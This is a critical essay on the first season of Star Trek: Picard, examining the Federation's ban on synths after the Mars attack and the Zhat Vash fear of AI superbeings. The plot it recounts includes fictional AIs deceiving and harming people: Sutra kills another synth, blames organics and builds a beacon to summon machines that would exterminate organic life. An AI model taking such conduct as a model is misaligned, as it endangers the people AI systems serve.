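# Star Trek: Picard, Season One: The Ban on Synthetic Life and the Fear of AI Superbeings

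## What is the season about, and which earlier stories does it build on?

*Star Trek: Picard* is an American science-fiction television series whose ten-episode first season ran from 23 January to 26 March 2020 on the streaming service CBS All Access. It belongs to *Star Trek*, a franchise of series and films that began in 1966 and imagines human life a few centuries from now. In that future, Earth is a member of the United Federation of Planets, an alliance of worlds with a common government, and most of the stories follow the crews of Starfleet, the Federation's exploratory and military service. The season opens in 2399. The Federation has banned the making of artificial people, called synths, because some of them appeared to carry out a massacre on Mars. The Zhat Vash, a secret order of Romulans, hunts the synths that remain. The Romulans are a secretive people and longtime rivals of the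 Federation.

The hero, Jean-Luc Picard, was the captain of the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94) and in four films, the last in 2002. Patrick Stewart has always played him. In those stories he is a diplomat at heart who lets everyone else speak first. By 2399 he is in his nineties and lives on his family's vineyard in France, where two Romulan refugees keep house for him. He had been leading the effort to evacuate the Romulans' home world before a supernova destroyed it, and he left Starfleet in protest when it abandoned the rescue after the attack on Mars.

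Michael Chabon, Akiva Goldsman, Kirsten Beyer and Alex Kurtzman created the series. Chabon, a Pulitzer Prize-winning novelist who had never run a television production, was the showrunner, in charge of the writing and filming day to day. The four told Moreland (2020), in *Exclusive Interview*, that they had first wanted Stewart for a single scene in a short film. Stewart did not want to return, and he recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *How novelist Michael Chabon lured Patrick Stewart back* that he asked for the pitch on paper, which is how he first came across Chabon. The writers also wanted to attract viewers who had never seen *Star Trek*, as Chabon explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Michael Chabon teleports into television*. Amazon Prime Video carried the series in more than 200 countries and territories, according to *My First Contact* (2020), an article on the franchise's official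 site.

A newcomer can follow the chase, but the argument about synths is harder to follow without knowing two older stories about an android named Data.

### The hearing over Data

Data is an officer on Picard's Enterprise. The scientist Noonien Soong built him, and nobody in Starfleet knows how to build another. He is highly capable, has no emotions in the early years of the series, and wants to become more human. In "The Measure of a Man", an episode first broadcast in February 1989, a cyberneticist named Bruce Maddox comes aboard with a plan to copy Data's memory into a computer, shut him down and take him apart to learn how to make more of him. Maddox promises to reassemble him afterwards. Data thinks the procedure is riskier than Maddox admits, and suspects that the copy would preserve the facts in his memory but not the feel of the experiences. He refuses, and when Starfleet orders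 him to comply, he resigns.

Maddox answers that Data cannot resign because he is Starfleet's property. He argues, reasonably, that nobody would let a starship's computer refuse a refit, and that nobody would protest if Data were a box on wheels. In his view, people take Data's side because he looks like them. The benefit could also be large, since every ship could have an android to do the dangerous jobs that now kill people.

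Phillipa Louvois, the Starfleet judge for the region, at first agrees with Maddox, but Picard demands a formal hearing. Louvois is short of lawyers, so she has Picard speak for Data and compels William Riker, Picard's second-in-command and Data's friend, to speak for Maddox. Riker argues the case well, presenting Data as a machine built by a man, and finishes by switching Data off.

During the recess, Picard thinks he has lost. He talks to Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, and she turns his attention from Data to what Maddox would do next. She says many worlds have had disposable creatures to do the work nobody else wanted. Maddox would produce an army of Datas, and their owners would never have to think about their welfare. Picard calls this slavery, a word Guinan has been avoiding.

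Back in court, Picard concedes nearly everything Riker has shown. He grants that Data is a machine and that a human made him, but replies that humans are machines of another kind and that parents make children without owning them. He asks Maddox what a being needs in order to count as sentient, and Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard gets him to admit that Data is intelligent, shows that Data knows where he is and what is at stake for him, and invites anyone present to say how to measure consciousness, which no one can do. Louvois rules that Data is free to choose. She does not know whether he has a soul, or whether she has one, but she thinks he should be free to explore that question himself.

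Louvois's ruling is narrow. She did not find that Data is conscious, and she set no test for other androids. In a later episode, "The Offspring", Data builds a daughter, and Picard has to argue the point again because the judgment seems to protect Data alone. The court also did not address Guinan's worry, since it stopped Maddox from dismantling Data against his will but did not forbid anyone to manufacture simpler androids by the hundred and put them to work. In the back story of *Picard*, the Federation has done this, and the androids work as labourers on Mars.

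By the end of the hearing, Maddox has stopped calling Data "it" and started calling him "he". Data bears no grudge and offers to help with the research once the methods are better. Thirty years later, Maddox makes Data's daughters.

### Data's death in *Nemesis*

In the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002), Picard is trapped aboard an enemy ship. The android Data reaches him, teleports him to safety, and then destroys the ship while still aboard. Earlier in the film, Data copied his memories into B-4, a cruder android of the same make. By the time of *Picard*, scientists have found B-4's brain too primitive to hold those memories and have put B-4 into storage in pieces.

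Picard has spent twenty years feeling guilty that Data died in his place. Maddox has used neurons salvaged from B-4 to grow new androids from what remains of Data's mind. This fictional technique, called fractal neuronic cloning, produces twins with bodies of flesh and blood.

### The plot

Romulan assassins break in on Dahj, a young woman who believes she is human, and kill her boyfriend. She kills the assassins with skills she did not know she had, sees Picard's face in a vision and goes to him for help. More assassins murder her in front of him. Agnes Jurati, a cyberneticist and Maddox's former lover, tells Picard that Dahj was probably Data's daughter and must have a twin. The twin, Soji, also believes she is human and works on a captured ship of the Borg, a collective of cyborgs that absorbs people by force. The Romulans control the ship, and Narek, a Romulan spy, is courting Soji to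 find out where she comes from.

Starfleet refuses to give Picard a ship, so he hires one. Jurati joins the crew without revealing that Commodore Oh, Starfleet's security chief and a Zhat Vash infiltrator, has shown her a vision of the horrors that synths will supposedly bring. After the crew free Maddox from a criminal who means to sell him, Jurati murders Maddox.

Narek draws clues to the location of Soji's home from her dreams, tells her she is not real and leaves her to die of radiation. She breaks out, meets Picard and escapes with him to the planet Nepenthe, where Riker and his wife, Deanna Troi, help her accept what she is. She leads the crew to Coppelius, the hidden planet where Maddox made her, a few days ahead of a Romulan fleet. Altan Soong, the son of Data's builder, lives there with a colony of synths. One of them, Sutra, an older android with Soji's face, wants to summon powerful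 artificial beings who would wipe out organic life. In the end, the Romulans retreat and the Federation lifts its ban.

### What the makers said it was about

Stewart's reasons for coming back were political. In Spokane Public Radio's interview *Patrick Stewart Didn't Want To Reprise Captain Picard In A Post-Brexit World* (2020), he said that he had always seen the European Union as a step towards a real Federation, and that Britain's decision to leave made him angry and embarrassed. He became interested once the producers described a Federation that had turned isolationist. Gizmodo quotes him as saying, more bluntly, that the world of the older series had been "too perfect and too protected", and that the new one was his response to Brexit and Donald Trump. Chabon took this as a reminder that science fiction is and always has been about the present, as he said in TrekToday's *Chabon: The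 Present Is The Future In Star Trek: Picard*.

The season reflects its times mostly through the Romulans. When Stewart was asked about this, he pointed to their story as refugees, according to TrekMovie's *Patrick Stewart Does Not Want Pandemic Storyline* (2020). In the fourth episode Picard returns to Vashti, a planet where he once resettled evacuees, and finds poverty, ethnic strife and a bar with a "Romulans Only" sign, which he tears down. In *Star Trek and human rights*, an essay for the Canadian Museum for Human Rights, Conway and Leeder (2020) note that the ship that brought one of the refugees there belonged to a class named after Raoul Wallenberg, the Swede who saved tens of thousands of Hungarian Jews. They compare Picard's public apology on Vashti with that of Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. In Baker and Pearson's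 *Return and Renewal*, a conversation between two scholars, Roberta Pearson interprets the Romulan rescue as an argument that strong states have a duty to refugees, and she thinks the echo of Brexit is deliberate.

Chabon's account is less partisan than Stewart's and kinder to the Federation. He told Moreland that the Federation and Picard had gone wrong in exactly the same way, by making promises that nearly impossible circumstances then forced them to break. His view allows that frightened governments can do bad things for reasons that are not contemptible, and viewers need to consider that possibility to take the ban seriously.

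The synths were one more group of outsiders in the season. In *‘Picard’ Promises Less Tech, More Humanity* (Hunt, 2020), Goldsman said the writers had the problems of marginalization and a lack of empathy in mind. After the finale, he said in Paste's *Star Trek* interview that *Star Trek* is always about how people see whoever is different from them. This year the "other" was the synths, and the question was whether inorganic life has the same right to exist as biological life. Hanelle Culpepper, who directed the first three episodes, told CBR that the team had discussed the Romulans as being like Muslims, a whole people whom others judge by the acts of a few. She filmed a scene of vineyard workers mistreating Picard's two Romulan housekeepers, but then cut it.

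This way of thinking fits the refugees better than it fits the synths. Nobody in the story has a good reason to fear a family that fled a supernova, so a plea for empathy is enough. But people who fear synths can cite a massacre and a prophecy. A writer who casts synths as the season's outsiders has partly assumed that this fear is prejudice before the plot has shown it.

The other purpose was to finish Data's story. Goldsman thought that *Nemesis* had cut short Data's years of wrestling with what it is to be human, and CinemaBlend's *Star Trek* report on the finale quotes him saying that Data needed to complete that journey. In TrekToday's *Chabon And Goldsman On Picard*, Goldsman called a last conversation between Picard and Data one of the season's "great organizing ideas." Beyer told Moreland that the writers would have left the subject alone if Data's death had meant nothing to them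 or to Stewart, and that it still meant a good deal to Stewart in particular. Chabon recalled, in TrekCore's *Star Trek* (2020) round-up of his interviews, that Brent Spiner, who plays Data, did not want the writers to "un-kill" the character, so Picard and Data could meet only in a simulation.

In these interviews the makers talk about Brexit, refugees, empathy and grief, and no one expresses a worry about any AI that exists or that engineers might soon build. Chabon came closest to discussing real AI while promoting "Calypso", a short *Star Trek* film he wrote in 2018 about a lonely ship's computer and the castaway it rescues. In TrekToday's *Chabon: Two Types of Computers And A.I.s In Trek*, he described two competing strands in the franchise. One consists of the mad computers of the 1960s, such as Nomad, which tries to sterilize humanity for being imperfect. The other is most fully developed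 in Data, an artificial human who makes people wonder what it means to be human. Both are storytelling traditions, and Chabon placed his own film in the second. *Picard* draws on both. Soji comes from Data, and the beings Sutra wants to summon are much closer to Nomad.

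## Why does the Federation ban synthetic life, and does the ban make sense?

The Federation banned synths because of what some of them did on a single day, 5 April 2385. Ordinary citizens in 2399 base their view of synths mostly on that day, and they are wrong about what happened.

### The attack on Mars

In 2385 Starfleet was assembling a fleet at Mars to rescue the Romulans. The fleet has ten thousand ferries in the first episode, according to the fan wiki Memory Delta, and twice as many in a later cartoon series, *Star Trek: Prodigy*, according to another fan wiki, Memory Alpha.

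The Utopia Planitia shipyards used A500s for some of their labour. These were androids designed for manual work by the Daystrom Institute, a Federation research centre. According to BreezeWiki's *A500*, they probably all had the same male body, with a letter and a number stencilled on the forehead, and they could tear titanium apart with their hands. They could talk and follow spoken instructions, but they did not understand jokes. Between shifts, the yard stored them in groups of twelve.

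The second episode opens on one of the synths, F8. On a public holiday, a small crew lets the synths out of what looks like a closet and starts the shift by making fun of F8. Women at Warp's *I never really cared for science-fiction* highlights one worker's line that you can't offend synths because "they're not people." Metawitches' recap of *Maps and Legends* (2020) points out that other workers are kinder and take F8's side.

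At lunch F8 goes still and his irises change. While the crew grumble about the food, he turns to the control panels on the wall and lowers the planet's shields. An alarm announces that "multiple synthetic units have been compromised." F8 shoots the co-workers who try to stop him. The orbital defences fail, ships begin firing on the planet, and F8 shoots himself in the head. Swapna Krishna's *Recap* for the franchise's official site takes it as clear that someone had programmed him to do this, and suggests that he destroyed himself so that nobody could examine his remains.

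The attack killed 92,143 people, according to the fan-wiki page *Mars*, and set fire to the planet's atmosphere, which is still burning in 2399. It also destroyed the shipyards and the rescue fleet. Picard tried to persuade Starfleet to continue the evacuation anyway. When it refused, he offered his resignation, and Starfleet accepted.

Fourteen years later Admiral Kirsten Clancy, the head of Starfleet, tells Picard that even before the attack, fourteen species had threatened to leave the Federation unless it stopped helping the Romulans. She adds that thousands of other species depended on the Federation holding together. Picard replies that the Federation does not get to decide whether a species lives or dies, and she says that it does. So the attack ended a mission that already faced political opposition. Gizmodo's *The Mars Attacks, 2385* puts the number of Romulans who then died in the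 supernova at hundreds of millions.

The Zhat Vash had taken control of the synths, though the public believed the synths had gone rogue. Commodore Oh had arranged it from inside Starfleet. According to Trek Report's *PICARD*, a detailed account of the eighth episode, she is half Romulan and half Vulcan, and the order planted her in Starfleet decades earlier to undermine the work of Data's builder, who was beginning to make androids. Picard and his former aide Raffi Musiker had once wondered why any Romulan would destroy a fleet meant to save Romulans. The official *Recap* of that episode explains that the Zhat Vash thought stopping artificial life mattered more than saving their own people. According to Memory Alpha, they had wanted a ban on synths all along, and the Federation imposed one.

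### What the ban covers

It is unclear exactly what the law forbids. Making synths is illegal, and a character in the first episode says that a "galactic treaty" forbids it, which suggests that other powers have signed too. Memory Alpha notes that the treaty could be the original ban or a later agreement. In the third episode, all research stops after the attack, but by 2399 scientists are allowed to do theoretical work. Jurati has spent the years since the attack isolated at Daystrom, where she can study synths but not build them.

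The bigger gap concerns synths who already exist. Memory Alpha describes a ban on synthetic lifeforms themselves, and Den of Geek's *Why Does the Federation Seem to Want Slaves?* reports that the Federation dismantled the remaining androids. The season spends hardly any time on this and never establishes what the law would require a Starfleet officer to do when meeting a synth who had committed no crime.

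Holograms are legal, even though some in earlier series were plainly self-aware. Cristóbal Rios, the pilot Picard hires, runs his ship with five holograms. Abigail Nussbaum (2020), a critic who reviewed the season in *One More Adventure*, thought a distinction between androids and holograms might have been acceptable in 1987 but now seems "positively arcane."

### What it costs

Riker and Troi lost their son Thad to a rare silicon-based disease. Doctors could have cured it with a positronic matrix, a piece of the technology used in android brains, but none were available after the ban. Keith R.A. DeCandido (2020), reviewing the episode for Reactor in *Baby steps…*, called this an unintended consequence of the ban but found the tragedy a little forced. A commenter under his review, the *Star Trek* novelist Christopher L. Bennett, called the link "incredibly contrived", since a disease of the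 body has no obvious connection with an android's brain.

Bennett is right about the biology, but Thad's death is believable as a result of policy. People who draft a broad ban in a hurry focus on the disaster that prompted it and will not know everything else that depends on the same technology. A medical exemption would have saved him, and it is odd that nobody seems to have added one in fourteen years.

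Starfleet ordered the killing of two synths. Rios served on the starship Ibn Majid under Alonzo Vandermeer, whom he thought of as a father. The crew met a small diplomatic ship carrying Beautiful Flower and Jana, who had the same face as Soji. Vandermeer had dinner with the two visitors and then killed them. Starfleet Security had sent him a secret order, a "black flag directive", warning that if he refused, his ship and everyone on it would be destroyed. When Rios confronted him, Vandermeer shot himself. Rios covered up the killings, broke down, and was out of Starfleet within six months.

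Oh gave the order, so the Federation was not simply responsible for it. She kept it secret and threatened a whole crew to enforce it, which suggests that the ban did not give captains a general licence to kill synths. But Vandermeer, a good man by Picard's account, believed the order was genuine. He found it credible that Starfleet would want two peaceful visitors dead because they were synths.

The ban may also have led to Romulan deaths. In a conversation in the magazine Strange Horizons (McCormack, Saadia and Bhatia, 2023), Una McCormack, who wrote a tie-in novel about the rescue, says the relief mission collapses because the ban removed the workers who were building its ships. The fourteen species Clancy mentions might have ended the mission even without the ban. But after losing its shipyards and banning the synthetic workers who built the ships, the Federation was not going to replace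 the fleet in time.

### Was it a reasonable response?

The best case for the ban rests on what the Federation's leaders knew in April 2385. The Federation's mass-produced androids had killed more than ninety thousand people, and nobody could explain why. The A500s shared one design, so what went wrong in some could presumably go wrong in the rest, and engineers could not guarantee a repair without finding the fault. Halting production was reversible and took nothing away from androids who did not exist yet. There was also an argument for a halt on the synths' behalf, since a government that cannot tell whether its workers are conscious has good reason to stop making more of them.

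I think that is a strong argument for a pause. But a pause needs an inquiry and a review date, and the season shows no sign of either. By 2399 the emergency measure has become the law. The ban also combines three questions that a careful government would have considered separately: who caused the attack, whether all synths carry the same risk, and what a ban on making synths does to those already alive.

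The A500s carried out the attack, but they did not decide on it. They were not to blame, whether they were mindless weapons or had minds that someone had taken over, in which case they were among the victims. They were still dangerous, because they could rip titanium and reach the controls of a planet's shields, and an enemy could reprogram them. A government that knew the whole truth might well have kept such androids out of those jobs, but it would also have looked for whoever reprogrammed them. The Federation instead banned the androids and left Oh in place, and by 2399 she was running Starfleet's security.

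The A500s are also a poor guide to other synths. Data served on the Enterprise for years and died to save Picard, while his brother Lore was a killer. Soji isn't harmless either, since she takes control of Rios's ship in under five minutes. Androids like these have characters of their own, so the danger they pose depends on what each of them wants, as it does with people. Holograms, like the A500s, can be tampered with. When Raffi asks Rios's five holograms about Jana, they cannot remember, evidently because somebody has interfered with their memories. These holograms also help to run a starship. If the Federation fears hijacked machines, the ban should cover holograms, and leaving them out makes it look like a ban on things that resemble the attackers.

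A rule that only forbade making more synths would not harm those who already exist, and nobody is wronged by never having been made. In practice, the ban does harm existing synths, because a law that treats them as contraband leaves them with nobody to turn to. Dahj's murder is an example. Oh herself tells Clancy that a secret Romulan operation on Earth would be an intolerable act of war. But as Metawitches observes, the operation's target was a banned synth, which makes the case less clear. If the Federation did dismantle the surviving A500s, it went much further than banning the manufacture of synths. Den of Geek calls this genocide, but that word is right only if the A500s had minds, and Krishna thinks they were "clearly non-sentient".

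### Did nobody suspect sabotage?

Nussbaum asks why the Federation immediately decided that the synths had gone mad, when it was far more plausible that someone had hacked them. The question is fair, because the alarm that day warned that the units had been compromised, and by the end of the scene Metawitches had guessed that someone was controlling them.

Raffi blamed the Tal Shiar, the Romulan secret police, soon after the attack, and by 2399 she had evidence that a high-ranking Starfleet officer had conspired with the Romulans, according to the official *Recap* of the third episode. Her theory was hard to believe because the Romulans had no obvious motive. Her career was over by then, and even Picard would not accept that a Starfleet officer was involved.

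This explains why one disgraced officer failed to convince anyone, but not why an institution that had the alarm on record never followed it up. The story would be better with some attempt to explain that. Nussbaum similarly complains that Oh's guilt shifts the blame from the Federation to an outside agitator. Greg Sanders, a reader commenting on her review, argues more generally that false-flag plots tend to turn stories about organisations and responsibility into stories about masterminds.

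The script addresses this only once, in the eighth episode, when Picard tells Rios that the ban was itself a betrayal, and that the Romulans may have set the trap but Starfleet stepped into it. That seems to me the right way to divide the blame. But Nussbaum is correct that most of the characters hardly seem to mind the ban. Even Riker and Troi, whose son died because of it, do not rage about it.

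### The workforce on Mars

Other critics are more troubled by the Federation's use of synthetic labour before the ban than by the ban itself. Twenty years before the ban, at the hearing over Data, Picard had warned against creating a race of disposable workers. TrekCore took the scene on Mars as a clear reference to that warning. Den of Geek describes the A500s as forced labourers whose colleagues insult them and keep them in cupboards, and finds it easy to sympathise with their killing spree. Giant Freakin Robot's *Picard Ruins Star Trek’s Most Powerful Moment* adds that Picard opposed the ban but had apparently not objected to the labour. Objecting would have been awkward for him because the A500s were building his fleet.

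The usual defence is that the A500s are not conscious, so using them is no worse than using a crane. McCormack's novel *The Last Best Hope* says so outright. In it, the engineer Geordi La Forge, an old shipmate of Picard and Data, asks for the androids, and Bruce Maddox designs them with a colleague, Estella Mackenzie. They are in mass production by 2383.

McCormack also explains why the Federation needs labourers when it has replicators, which make objects on demand. The television series leaves this open. She told Strange Horizons that in her novel some part of the shipbuilding was so delicate that it had to be crafted rather than machined, and the rescue needed it done on an industrial scale. This explanation comes from a tie-in novelist and isn't established on screen, but it gives the Federation a much better motive than laziness, namely saving an enormous number of people before a deadline.

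It also weakens the defence a little, because work that needs a craftsman's touch may need something like a craftsman's judgment. The only on-screen evidence that F8 has no inner life is that he is slow to get a joke, which was also true of Data. The A500s may well be mindless, but Data won his hearing partly because nobody there could say how to measure consciousness, and nothing in the season suggests that anyone has since found out. Nussbaum, replying to a reader, said that the season should have addressed whether it is permissible to enslave intelligent beings because you made them for a task. The season focuses instead on whether synths are good or evil.

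### The repeal

The Federation lifts the ban off screen at the end of the season, soon after Riker arrives at Coppelius with a fleet and announces that the synths there are under Federation protection. Nussbaum found this glib. She argued that the writers showed how far the Federation had sunk, dropped the subject for most of the season, and then fixed everything at once for the sake of a grand climax. She also thought the result was untenable, because any synth can apparently summon the beings who would wipe out organic life, and one colony has just shown that it is willing to.

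By the eighth episode, Clancy has conceded that Picard is on to something and promised him a squadron. Once Starfleet knows that Oh arranged the attack on Mars, the original reason for the ban is gone, and a government that banned synths only because of that attack could change its mind quickly. If the ban really is a treaty, the other signatories should have had a say, but the season does not address this.

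The old reason for the ban disappears in the same week that a better one emerges, since Coppelius came much closer to ending organic life than the A500s ever did. That would not justify bringing back the same ban, which was badly drawn even for its own purpose, but it would justify some rules, such as protecting synths against outside control and watching for any attempt to signal the superbeings. Synths would also need a legal right to refuse work. Without one, a plain repeal would leave the Federation free to build another line of A500s and store them in a closet again.

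## What do the Zhat Vash fear, and does the ending prove them right?

The Zhat Vash believe that any people who make sufficiently advanced synths will bring about their own extinction. They take this from the Admonition, a store of ancient memories on a dead planet called Aia.

### The warning on Aia

Aia, also known as the Grief World, sits in the middle of eight suns. TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, notes that astronomers know of only two star systems with seven stars and none with eight, because groups that large tend to break up. In the story, someone moved the suns there two or three hundred thousand years ago as a signpost that no spacefaring people could miss. According to Memory Alpha, Romulan explorers investigated the system centuries before the season begins and founded the Zhat Vash because of what they saw there. The system no longer appears on modern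 Romulan star charts, and the order encourages everyone to think it is a legend.

The eighth episode opens there fourteen years before the main story, with Commodore Oh leading a group of Romulan women to the Admonition. She tells them that their foremothers found a record of "the grim fate of the civilization that perished here" (quoted by Space.com) and warns that it will drive some of them mad. One woman shoots herself, another beats her head with a rock, and a third tears at her face. Narissa, the sister of the spy Narek, stands still and sheds a tear. Her aunt Ramdha also survives, but with her mind damaged. When the Borg later absorb Ramdha, her memory of the Admonition is so terrible that the Collective cuts off the ship carrying her, where Soji works when the season begins.

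The women see dead animals, a foetus and a robotic face that briefly turns into Data's. The recording is too old to contain a picture of Data, so unless the shot is there only for the audience, some of the vision presumably comes from the women themselves.

The Zhat Vash conclude that once a people develops artificial life past a certain threshold, someone or something arrives to destroy them. Jurati explains this to Picard after she wakes from a coma. She knows the vision because Oh forced it on her through a mind meld, a technique that the Vulcans, the Romulans' cousins, use to join two minds. The order believes that Data fell short of the threshold and that Soji is past it.

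The order has also mixed the vision with an older Romulan myth. WhatCulture's *10 Times Star Trek Foretold The Apocalypse* describes the myth as a story about demon twin sisters. One dies, and the other, Seb-Cheneb, blows a horn to summon monsters that devour everyone. According to the article, it is unclear how the two became one belief. Unlike the vision, the myth has a culprit, and the Zhat Vash decide that she is Soji. In the finale, Narek tells the tale beside a campfire. Elnor, a young Romulan swordsman who travels with Picard, has heard it before and thinks it is only a story. When Raffi asks Narek whether he believes in the prophecy, he answers that it is history, and that history always repeats itself.

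After the eighth episode, Jammer's Reviews, a long-running *Star Trek* review site, expected the doomsday claim to turn out to be one shadowy group's misinterpretation. The review also asked why anyone would make a warning that drives people to kill themselves before they can heed it, a question the ninth episode answers.

### Sutra's reading

Sutra suspects that the Admonition harms Romulans because its makers recorded it for synthetic minds. She admires Vulcan culture and has taught herself the mind meld, which she uses to take the vision from Jurati. She can understand its message, which is that organic beings create synths because they yearn for perfection, but will try to destroy them after realising that synths do not age or die. The message promises that an alliance of synthetic life, watching from beyond time and space, will come if a synth signals. The promise ends, "Your evolution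 will be their extinction." The recording also includes the frequencies for the call.

According to Memory Alpha, the senders were synths whose makers had turned on them. They wiped out their makers, created the eight-star system, left the memories for later synths and departed for another dimension.

Organic life dies in both readings, but the trigger differs. The Zhat Vash think that making an advanced synth is enough to bring the destroyers. In Sutra's version, the alliance waits for a call. If she is right, a government that fears the alliance can let synths exist as long as it makes sure that none of them has both the means and a reason to call.

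Sutra is also trusting strangers. She got the message third-hand, from Oh through Jurati, and has only the alliance's word that it will protect the synths. The official *Recap* of the ninth episode accepts her reading, and in the finale the signal does bring something. But nobody on Coppelius asks what happened to the last synths who called, or what the alliance would want from them afterwards.

### The crisis on Coppelius

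Soon after Picard's crew land, a long-range scan shows 218 Romulan warships on the way. The colony's main defence is a small stock of giant flying orchids that drain a ship's power. In the battle, the orchids reduce the fleet to about two hundred ships.

Soji suggests that the synths escape on Rios's ship. Picard also offers to take them aboard, and promises to speak for them and demand that the Federation end its ban. Altan Soong replies that the Federation ignored Picard after the attack on Mars and will ignore him again, and puts him under house arrest. Sutra calls the ban "a way of exterminating us in advance" and sees little difference between the Federation and the Romulans.

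The colony has captured Narek. Sutra secretly frees him, and Saga, the synth guarding him, dies with her own brooch through her eye. Sutra cites the death as proof that organic beings will always hurt synths. She proposes building a beacon to summon the alliance, which would destroy the approaching fleet and then all other organic life. Soji sides with her.

According to Metawitches, Soji tells Picard in the finale that until now organic beings have made all the life-and-death choices for synths, and she implies that her people have no other way out. Picard calls this a failure of imagination. Meanwhile, Narek persuades Rios, Raffi and Elnor to help him smuggle explosives into the colony. Soong recovers the last images from Saga's eye, discovers that Sutra killed Saga, and switches Sutra off. The bomb almost reaches the beacon, but Soji grabs it and throws it into the sky.

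Jurati helps Picard escape, and they fly up to delay the Romulans by filling their sensors with false copies of the ship. Oh orders her fleet to sterilise the whole planet, although the synths live in a single settlement. Soji lights the beacon and a portal opens. Then Riker arrives with a Starfleet armada and declares the planet a Federation protectorate.

Picard has a fatal brain disease. He has gone up ready to give his life for the synths, and at his request Jurati has injected him with a stimulant that keeps him going but hastens his death. He asks Soji to shut down the beacon and show the Romulans that they are wrong about her. She asks whether he means the same Federation that threw synths on the scrap heap. He replies that if his side wanted to destroy her, it would have joined the Romulans, and that he trusts her to choose well. Metal tentacles are already reaching through the portal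 when she smashes the controls. The portal closes and Oh takes her fleet home.

### Were the Zhat Vash right?

The Zhat Vash believe that the destroyers exist and could kill everyone, and that advanced synths will inevitably bring them. The ending treats these two claims differently. Picard's side disputes the second, arguing that synths would call for the destroyers only because others persecute them.

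The Zhat Vash are right that the destroyers exist. Something answered the beacon almost at once, and if Memory Alpha's history is correct, its makers could rearrange stars. Nobody sees it kill anyone, partly because of a production deadline. Goldsman told Paste that he would not have minded showing the creature's body, but the team could not work out its design in time, so they showed only the tip. Even so, anyone on Coppelius would have been foolish to assume it was harmless.

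The Zhat Vash are wrong that every synth will inevitably call the alliance, because Soji had the beacon running and shut it down. Data was loyal to his friends until he died, and Jana came on a diplomatic mission, but they are weaker evidence because, as far as anyone knows, neither had heard of the alliance. TV Tropes argues that some earlier synths in the franchise would have called if they had known how. Data's murderous brother Lore is an obvious candidate.

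But a more careful member of the order would not need to claim inevitability, because a single call could be enough to kill everyone. Suppose that only one synth in a thousand would ever make the call, and that each decides independently. In a population of three thousand, the probability that at least one would call is about 95 per cent. Soji's decency does not change that probability. It would be lower if fewer synths knew the signal or had a reason to use it, but the Zhat Vash increased both numbers.

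There is good evidence that persecution matters. A Starfleet captain killed Sutra's twin, Jana, and the colony adopted Sutra's plan when a fleet was on its way to kill everyone there. But Soji first responded to the same fleet by suggesting they run away, and Sutra thought she needed a murder to win the others over. Metawitches is right that even the hatred of the Zhat Vash falls far short of killing all organic life. Persecution made the colony willing to listen to Sutra, but it does not explain why she wanted to kill people who had never heard of Coppelius.

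### How the prophecy nearly fulfilled itself

TV Tropes describes the plot as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the Zhat Vash's persecution of synths makes the synths more willing to summon the destroyers. That is right, though others could also have acted differently.

The alliance of synthetic beings can move stars, so it could presumably carry a threatened colony to safety, but it offers to exterminate organic life instead. It also tells all synths who can read its message that their makers will try to destroy them, a prophecy Sutra believes as completely as Oh believes hers.

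The Romulans who found the Admonition could have shared it with other peoples and asked for help understanding it. Instead, they kept it secret and passed it on through a ritual that killed most initiates or damaged their minds, which made it hard to find out whether the founders had made a mistake. The Zhat Vash could later have asked Data to read it. This would have been risky, because a synth who can read the message can also answer it, but Data had a long record of loyalty and could have told them that the destroyers come only when called. Trying to destroy the recording would have been safer, but the Zhat Vash preserved it for centuries, even though it held the only known instructions for summoning the destroyers they feared.

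After the Zhat Vash arranged the attack on Mars, the Federation's ban drove Maddox into hiding, and most of his synths grew up knowing almost nobody but their makers. When Jana and Beautiful Flower went to meet other people, Oh had them killed. TV Tropes points out that Jana and Sutra fit the myth of the twins much better than Dahj and Soji do, because one sister dies and the other tries to summon the demons. On that reading, Oh fulfilled the first half of the prophecy by having Jana killed.

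Oh's worst mistake was the mind meld with Jurati. It recruited Jurati, but she then carried the Admonition to Coppelius, where Sutra took it from her mind, along with the frequencies for contacting the AI superbeings. Without the vision Oh had shared, the colony would still have faced a fleet but would have had no way to call the superbeings for help.

Both sides still had choices once the fleet was on its way. Oh could have blockaded the planet or demanded talks. The synths could have tried to escape, though this was a worse option than Picard suggested, because Rios's ship had no power and the ban still applied in Federation space. They could also have told Oh about the beacon and offered to leave it off if she withdrew. Nobody tried this. Oh might have attacked sooner in response, and Sutra wanted more than a withdrawal.

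Picard had asked Starfleet for help the day before, and when Riker arrived, the synths no longer had to choose between dying and killing everyone else. According to the official *Recap* of the finale, Soji does not really want to wipe out organic life, but will choose her own people if she is convinced that only one side can survive. By the time Picard makes his last appeal, she has good reason to think both can. Her change of heart is therefore more sensible than it looks, but it is also weaker evidence of her goodness, because she gave up the weapon only after someone else had offered to protect her.

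### What critics made of the ending

Many reviewers were unconvinced. Gavia Baker-Whitelaw wrote in her Daily Dot recap of the finale that Soji and Sutra "prove the Zhat Vash right" by building the beacon, since synths turn out to be an existential threat after all. She could accept this as a political story like those in the X-Men comics, where one leader of a persecuted minority wants war and another wants to fit in, but she objected that Soji has to change her moral outlook more than once in about a day. She also thought that neither Soji nor Picard faces up to the fact that the plan means killing billions of people, including Riker and Troi's young daughter, whom Soji had befriended three episodes earlier.

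That last criticism is hard to answer. Sutra has barely met anyone from outside the colony, but Soji lived as a human for three years. A scene of Soji thinking about the people she knew would have made her decisions to build the beacon and then to stop it easier to believe.

Jammer's Reviews' *Et in Arcadia Ego, Part 1* gives the ninth episode two stars and criticizes the machine uprising as "pretty much the only story that ever seems to get told about AI". It also calls the dispute between Picard and the synths underdeveloped as a philosophical dilemma. Picard appeals to Starfleet's values, the synths point out that Starfleet banned them, and the argument goes no further. Trekking with Dennis' *Et in Arcadia Ego* faults the finale for being rushed and having too much plot, after eight episodes that built the story slowly and well.

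Christ and Pop Culture's *Star Trek: Picard’s Beautiful Failure of Imagination* gives the ending its warmest defence. It accepts that the Romulans' fear "isn't baseless", since Sutra plans to do exactly what they dread. But Picard risks all sentient life to give Soji the chance to choose, and her choice proves Narek wrong about history repeating itself. Den of Geek also found the climax powerful, because Picard wins by trusting Soji and lives by the values he preaches.

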